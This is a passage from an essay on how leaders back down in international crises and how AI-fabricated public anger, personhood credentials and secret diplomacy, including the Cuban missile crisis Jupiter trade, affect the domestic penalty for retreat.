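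X's location labels immediately surprised users. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts claiming to belong to women who supported Trump appeared to be in Thailand. But some labels were wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that X placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. Errors can arise when a user travels or uses a VPN, a service that sends traffic through another country. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that some accounts' locations were wrong because the company had used an outdated method to estimate them.

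In the island crisis, location labels would be available immediately, and they would provide a useful warning if a thousand "local fishermen" were posting from another continent. But an account based abroad may belong to a real citizen with relatives on the coast and a vote at the next election. And if a rival politician ran a troll farm in the capital, its accounts would be accurately labelled as domestic, which would make them look more trustworthy. A foreign location also doesn't show that a government is responsible. Fortune reported no evidence of links between foreign states and the accounts exposed that November, and many people abroad run political accounts to make money.

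The labels also depend on one company, which can change or remove them at any time.

### One person, one account

A personhood credential would address the problem from the other end, by letting real people prove that they are real. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a system that would do this without revealing who they are. It could work like this:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that he or she is a real individual who has not already received a credential. This might involve showing a passport.
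2. The issuer puts a credential on the person's phone, where it is tied to a secret number that only the phone knows.
3. When the person joins a social network, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The phone also combines its secret number with the name of the network to produce a code. The same phone always produces the same code for that network, so the network can refuse a second account.
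5. Another network gets a different code, so the two cannot work out that they have the same customer. Even the issuer cannot follow the person from site to site.

A platform could let accounts without credentials keep posting and report, for example, that 10,000 accounts were demanding war over the island and that 600 of them had credentials. Someone faking public anger could then no longer pass off a thousand copies of a program as a thousand citizens.

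The 600 could still post text written by AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which checks its participants' identity documents. In the study, 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may not have used AI, but the identity check could not guarantee that a person had written the answer. Even if the 600 wrote their own posts, they could be as unrepresentative of the public as any other 600 people who chose to post.

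People could also sell or lend their credentials. A fabricator who paid a thousand poor people for theirs would again have a thousand accounts, although each would cost far more than a bot. Schroeder and colleagues suggest making people reverify their identity from time to time, which would make stolen and rented credentials less useful. They also warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if they have to identify themselves to anyone.

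The European Union's digital identity wallet has some of the features of a personhood credential. A 2024 law requires each member state to offer its residents the wallet by the end of 2026. It is a phone app that lets people prove who they are, or a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18. To enforce a limit of one account per person, the wallet would need to give each platform a consistent code for each person. The law also protects people who choose not to use the wallet, so a platform could not easily require it for posting.

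World ID comes closer to what Adler and colleagues proposed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped found the project behind it. A device photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that the same person has not registered before. In 2023, black-market traders in China were selling credentials registered to people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting data there.

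Once most people had credentials, a government could use them to check almost instantly whether a crowd was real. If only a tenth of the population had them, the check would mainly measure the opinions of that tenth. Credentials would also be weak evidence about a crowd in another country. If the neighbour's government issued them, it could give them to as many invented citizens as it liked, and the prime minister would be foolish to take those citizens' anger as proof that her opponent could not back down.

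### When a government dismisses real anger

These checks all give leaders a respectable reason to ignore people. In the earlier example, a prime minister who dismissed all outrage because some of it was fake made a damaging retreat whenever the anger turned out to be real. The temptation to dismiss critics is strongest for leaders who already want to believe that those critics are bots. Many people wanted to believe this about their opponents when they thought that strikes on Yandex had silenced them.

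In war, people already use the existence of AI fakes to dismiss genuine evidence. Researchers call the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case from Iran, where American strikes hit a primary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was real. In another case, a young man displaced in Gaza spent hours trying to convince strangers that he existed, after they decided he was AI-generated because the English on his blanket was misspelled.

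Exposing a fake can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as evidence of the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. Fact-checkers exposed the image as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the government cast doubt on all the evidence of the killings, including what was genuine.

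These cases concern evidence of violence, but politicians also make such claims about public opinion. In November 2025, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that bots and paid accounts were promoting a protest against her government in the name of Generation Z. Thousands of people then marched in Mexico City. Even if she was right about the bots, the marchers were real, and proof of artificial promotion would not show how many other Mexicans shared their anger.

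In an international crisis, a leader could dismiss doves as bots as easily as hawks. If voters send a prime minister who wants a war many appeals not to fight over the island, she can blame the neighbour's bots, and the claim would be plausible because the neighbour does gain if she retreats. She would then be discarding the best evidence that her voters would forgive her for backing down, and other doves might keep quiet for fear of looking like foreign agents. False suspicion of bots would leave her less room to back down, even though nobody had faked an opinion.

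A prime minister who wrongly dismisses real hawks as fake runs a different risk. They would be angry about the retreat, and they would also have heard their own prime minister say they did not exist. Some might protest in the streets to prove her wrong. She could reduce this risk by publicly stating only what investigators had established, such as that a named network ran 3,000 accounts, and making no claim about the rest.

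A politician's staff can check by hand whether messages are genuine. If a member of parliament receives 300 emails about the island, an aide can phone 30 of the senders, chosen at random. If 25 confirm that they wrote, most of the emails are probably genuine. If 20 say they have never heard of the campaign, the party has good reason to investigate. People who don't answer should count as unknown, because many real voters ignore calls from strangers. The calls would take an afternoon, and the aide could also ask how strongly each person felt.

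Someone other than the prime minister's political staff should decide whether to call a campaign fake, because those staff would suffer if the anger were real. In 2021 France created an agency called Viginum to detect foreign interference in online debate, and it publishes some of its findings. An outside committee monitors its work, but the agency belongs to a department that answers to the prime minister. That reporting line is convenient when the government needs a quick answer in a crisis, but it gives the opposition a reason to doubt a finding that the government's critics are foreign bots.

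## How can a leader back down when the public is angry?

When her deadline arrives, the prime minister may still not know how much of the anger is real. Giving up the island could leave her worse off by either 5 or 15, while war would leave her worse off by 10. If she can cut the penalty for giving up the island by more than a third, even 15 falls below 10, so she can retreat without finding out which figure was right. Methods of softening an audience cost are therefore useful against fabricated opinion, although researchers studied them with real voters in mind.

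Softening the penalty for backing down can weaken the leader's threat, because it worries the neighbour less if he knows she has an easy way out. She would like the penalty to look heavy while he is deciding and turn out to be light afterwards, and he has good reason to suspect this.

### Giving a reason

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, approval of a president who dropped a threat was 29 percent. It rose to 65 percent if the president had received new information that fighting was against American interests and military experts agreed. That was higher than the 51 percent approval for a president who stayed out from the start.

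Levy and colleagues took this idea from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose 2012 experiment found a much smaller advantage. There, 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved, and the difference was not statistically significant. A good reason for backing down can probably remove most of the penalty, but whether it makes a leader more popular than staying out is less certain.

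Levy and colleagues then ran a smaller survey to see whether the new intelligence or the experts' agreement made the difference. Each helped on its own, and the intelligence helped slightly more. But the researchers told respondents as fact that the president had received the information. Real voters would have only the government's word for it, and might remember the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

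Evers and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the president said only that backing down was "in America's interest". This justification reduced the penalty for both Trump and Obama, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted it from him.

Some reasons for backing down work better than others. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war*, surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021 about a scenario in which China occupies part of the Senkaku Islands and Japan's government takes a tough stance, then drops it. The table compares each reason with a retreat that the government didn't explain.

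| What the government said or did | China, 2015 | Japan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or asked for United Nations mediation | Approval rose | Approval rose, among the largest effects |
| Cited the economic cost of conflict | Approval rose | No clear effect |
| Pledged economic sanctions instead of force | Approval rose | Not tested |
| Invoked the country's peaceful identity | Approval rose | Not tested |
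| Took the dispute to an international court | Not tested | Approval rose, among the largest effects |
| Cited the likely casualties | Not tested | Approval rose by 17 points |
| Retreated because of a military threat | Approval fell (threat from the US) | Approval rose by 15 points (threat of war from China) |

The Japanese and Chinese publics reacted in opposite ways to a military threat. Nguyen Cao points to Japan's strong anti-war sentiment, which could make avoiding a war with China look sensible. In China, giving way to the United States probably looked like submission. According to Kai Quek's entry in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* pages, the drop in approval was especially sharp among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains China's leaders, American threats meant to force them to back down could make backing down harder.

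The economic argument may have failed in Japan because the country had already lost territory. Learning about trade with China increased support for peaceful solutions in another Japanese experiment, in which China had not seized anything. The prime minister's neighbour is already on her island, so her situation is closer to Nguyen Cao's. She would probably do better to announce a court case than to talk about lost exports.

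None of the reasons made retreat popular in Japan. On a scale from −2 to 2, average approval was −0.52 when the government gave no reason and −0.07 when it cited casualties. Nguyen Cao did not test a version in which Japan sent troops, so we cannot tell from his results whether an explained retreat would have been more popular than fighting.

Respondents in these surveys read the government's reason with nobody disputing it, so we can only infer how AI-made opinion would affect such explanations. In a real crisis, a swarm of fake accounts could post hundreds of different rebuttals before the prime minister had finished speaking. They might do the most damage by attacking the part of her explanation that voters cannot check. If she said that her generals had advised against an attack, accounts posing as retired officers could insist that the army was ready and that she had overruled it. She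 could protect herself by having the generals speak in public, and by publishing as much of the intelligence as she safely could when she announced her decision.

Giving reasons also works less well on the people who are angriest. The University of Hong Kong's pages describe experiments by Samuel Chan and Quek on the arguments China's government uses to restrain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They were less effective on highly patriotic citizens.

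### Doing something smaller

A leader who has threatened force can take a milder action instead of doing nothing. Lin-Greenberg calls this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) and gives the example of imposing sanctions after threatening military action. He argues that this substitution can reduce the audience cost. Evidence for this comes from the Chinese respondents who preferred a retreat with sanctions to one without, and from the Japanese respondents who approved of going to court.

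The milder action should probably not be military, because a small military action increased the penalty in Tomz's experiments and could start the war the leader was trying to avoid.

Substitution has not always satisfied critics. Obama's 2013 agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons arguably achieved more than a few days of bombing would have, but he still believed backing down had hurt him.

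It may also fail when the leader has broken a promise to an ally. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu studied such cases. According to the University of Hong Kong, various ways of sidestepping that soften the penalty for an empty threat did not work in them, although people were more forgiving when keeping the promise would have been costly. A prime minister who had promised to defend another country's island might therefore have less room to back down than one who had threatened to retake one of her own country's islands.

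A fabricator could try to persuade people that the smaller action is worthless. If the prime minister closed her ports to the neighbour's ships, fake accounts might repeat her promise to send troops and joke that she had sent customs officers instead. This would work best against measures such as sanctions, whose results usually take months to appear.

### The missiles in Turkey

Leaders can also hide what they give up. The best-known example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That September, President John F. Kennedy had publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, his advisers showed him photographs of Soviet missile sites there. He remarked that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care, but that since it had ruled the missiles out, it now had to act.

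Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. On 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked the United States to remove its 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, which were within range of Soviet cities, in return. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think this a fair trade. But accepting it openly would have looked like betraying an ally under threat, ten days before congressional elections.

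That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert repeated the public American offer not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. He also said that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, as long as Moscow kept quiet about it. Only a handful of the president's advisers knew. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles, and the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

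Both sides worked hard to keep the secret. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing, Robert Kennedy gave it back, saying that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. That December, a magazine article accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of having wanted "a Munich" because he had suggested giving up American bases in a trade much like the one the president had secretly made.

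The case is good evidence that a leader feared a penalty and used secrecy to avoid it, but weaker evidence that secrecy prevented a war. Khrushchev seems to have been ready to accept the public terms before Dobrynin's report reached him. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said in 1987 that the president had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the trade openly. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy might have accepted the penalty in the end. Besides American voters, Kennedy had to worry about Turkey and the other NATO allies, who might have concluded that the United States would bargain away their defences.

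The secret hurt Khrushchev more. He could not tell his critics what he had gained, so his retreat looked more one-sided than it was. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints.

### Why a private threat can work

The prime minister could have avoided much of her trouble by delivering her ultimatum in private. Fearon's theory suggests that this would have been useless, because a leader faces no penalty at home for abandoning a threat the public never heard. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, replied that the leader who receives a threat also has to answer to a public. In his model, a private threat is less believable than a public one but can be just as effective at getting the other side to give way.

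The neighbour's position in the island dispute shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, giving up the island was worth 0 to him and war was worth −10. Suppose that the reaction at home would make giving it up after a public ultimatum worth −20. He would then prefer war even if he were certain that the prime minister would fight, so the public threat would fail despite being more convincing. After a private ultimatum, he could call the withdrawal a routine rotation of troops and lose nothing at home. He would leave if he were more than about 91 percent sure that she would fight. *Efficient Secrecy* explains that secrecy protects leaders from the domestic consequences of giving in.

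Privacy therefore protects both leaders from a fake crowd, because the crowd needs a public event to be angry about. But a private threat still has to be believable enough to make the neighbour leave. If he were only 70 percent sure that she would fight, he would stay.

Governments can also hide the fighting. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes keep quiet about each other's covert operations to stop a war from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American intelligence knew because it heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the government did not tell the public. Paul Nitze, an official at the time, later said that people would have expected the government to do something about it. Neither side had made a threat about the pilots, so secrecy was a way to avoid hawkish pressure rather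 than an audience cost.

### What if the secret gets out?

A secret compromise that leaks can hurt a leader more than an open one. In December 1935, after Italy had invaded Ethiopia, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, secretly agreed with France's prime minister, Pierre Laval, to offer Italy a large part of the country. Hoare's party had won an election a month earlier after promising to support the League of Nations against such aggression. French newspapers printed the terms within days. Many voters wrote to their members of parliament to protest, the cabinet dropped the plan, and Hoare resigned on 18 December. Voters had learned of the concession and the deception together, and not from their own government. Paetongtarn's leaked phone call did similar damage in 2025.

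AI makes it easy to fabricate such a leak. Someone could release a recording in which the prime minister's cloned voice offers to give up the fishing grounds as well as the island. If she has offered nothing, she can deny it, although the denial may reach fewer people than the recording. If she is negotiating in secret, her choice is harder. If she denies the false concessions one by one, journalists will notice when she declines to deny a true one. If she refuses to comment on any of them, even the most damaging fake goes unanswered. And if she denies everything, she will be caught lying when the real terms emerge.

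Fakes could also help keep a secret. After a week of forged recordings, the public might dismiss a genuine one, as people have dismissed real photographs from wars. That would protect the talks, but it would let a leader deny things that voters had a right to know. Both effects are inferences, since the leaks that ended Hoare's and Paetongtarn's plans were genuine.

### Leaving a way out

Leaders can take some of the most effective precautions before a crisis reaches its last step. One is to keep threats vague, since Trager and Vavreck found that the public punishes leaders less for dropping vague threats. China's leaders may rely on this. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major war, while keeping up fierce rhetoric. But an opponent may take a vague threat for a bluff, and fake accounts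 could press a leader to be specific.

A leader who intends to retreat should do it early, before the audience cost grows, but one who has not yet spoken publicly gains from waiting. Kennedy had six days before the public knew about the missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers favoured an air strike at first, and he said in December 1962 that if they had acted in the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less wisely. A modern leader would be unlikely to get six days, because private companies sell satellite photographs and people online study them. She could still ask for mediation or an inquiry, which would give her time to commission a poll and let short-lived anger fade.

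The other government can also make a retreat easier. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, points out that a leader's opponent has an interest in freeing her from a public commitment. In his experiments, a counterthreat, a reassurance and an appeal to norms of behaviour could all reduce public disapproval of backing down. In the island dispute, the neighbour might promise never to put missiles there, so that the prime minister could say the danger had passed. The finding on counterthreats fits the Japanese results but not the Chinese ones, so a leader who threatens an opponent to help her retreat cannot be sure how the opponent's public will react.

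Each government can then tell its people that it has won, as India's and Pakistan's did in 2025. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek, 2024) tested this in China during the trade war with the United States. Some ways of presenting a concession as a victory made people feel that China had won and reduced the political damage to its government. But when the American government described the outcome the same way, this could undo the benefit, even if the United States was backing down. Claiming a shared victory therefore works best when each public hears mainly from its own government.

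A fabricator may be able to do the most with the least effort at this point. Even if the neighbour's leader kept his side of the bargain and didn't claim victory, fake accounts posing as his citizens could celebrate the prime minister's humiliation in her country's language, and her own newspapers might quote them. The two governments could agree on a joint statement in advance and refer every question to it, though this would not prevent other people from gloating.

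If both sides make concessions, each may have less to gloat about. Surveys during the US-China trade war found that 67 to 72 percent of American and 77 to 84 percent of Chinese respondents approved when their government answered a tariff cut with one of its own. Support fell sharply when the other country gave back less than it had received. Tariff cuts are easier to match than concessions over islands, though, because a government can cut tariffs by any amount.

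A retreat that voters forgive may still damage a leader's reputation abroad. Shoko Kohama, Quek and Atsushi Tago ran experiments in Japan based on its real dispute with China. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, the methods that reduced the domestic penalty for backing down generally did not repair the country's reputation among foreigners. A prime minister who used them could stay in office but still find that the other country took her next threat less seriously.

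### Who loses if voters cannot punish a retreat?

A leader can use any of these methods to escape the anger of real voters as well as anger faked by a swarm, even when those voters understand the crisis well and think she handled it badly. Voters' power to punish her also discourages her from making careless threats.

Voters keep most of this power when a leader backs down openly. If the prime minister explains her retreat or imposes sanctions instead of invading, voters can reject the explanation or call the sanctions feeble. The objection is stronger when she justifies her decision with intelligence that nobody else can see. It is strongest when she makes a concession in secret, because voters cannot judge what they don't know about.

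The Cuban missile crisis shows how hiding a concession can do harm later. In February 1963, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a congressional committee that there had been no deal over the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Several of Kennedy's advisers did not publicly acknowledge until 1982 that he had secretly assured the Soviets the missiles would be removed. One of them, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that the secrecy had misled their colleagues, their successors and the country's allies, and had encouraged the belief that standing firm was enough. Kennedy apparently never told his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who took over in 1963 and soon had to decide whether to compromise in Vietnam. The secrecy may have helped Kennedy to compromise but made it harder for later presidents to do so, by leading Americans to believe that strong presidents do not make such deals.

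Defenders of secret diplomacy usually argue that the result can justify it. E-International Relations describes a version of this argument in which more important outcomes justify more secrecy and deception. It cites Henry Kissinger's claim that his secret talks with North Vietnam between 1970 and 1972 made progress that the public ones did not. Few outcomes matter more than avoiding a nuclear war, so the Jupiter deal is easy to defend by this standard. But the person who decides whether the outcome is important enough is usually the one whose career the secret protects, and Kissinger was likewise judging his own work.

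One compromise is to limit how long the terms stay secret. The prime minister could brief opposition leaders in confidence before agreeing to anything, and a law could require her to publish the terms before the next election. Fabricated anger would probably have faded by then, and voters who still objected after months of reflection could vote her out. This would not help if bots had already turned real party members against her, or if a briefed politician leaked the terms. It could also deter the other side, which may need the secret kept for longer. Under such a law, Kennedy would have had to reveal the Jupiter trade before the 1964 election, so he might never have offered it.
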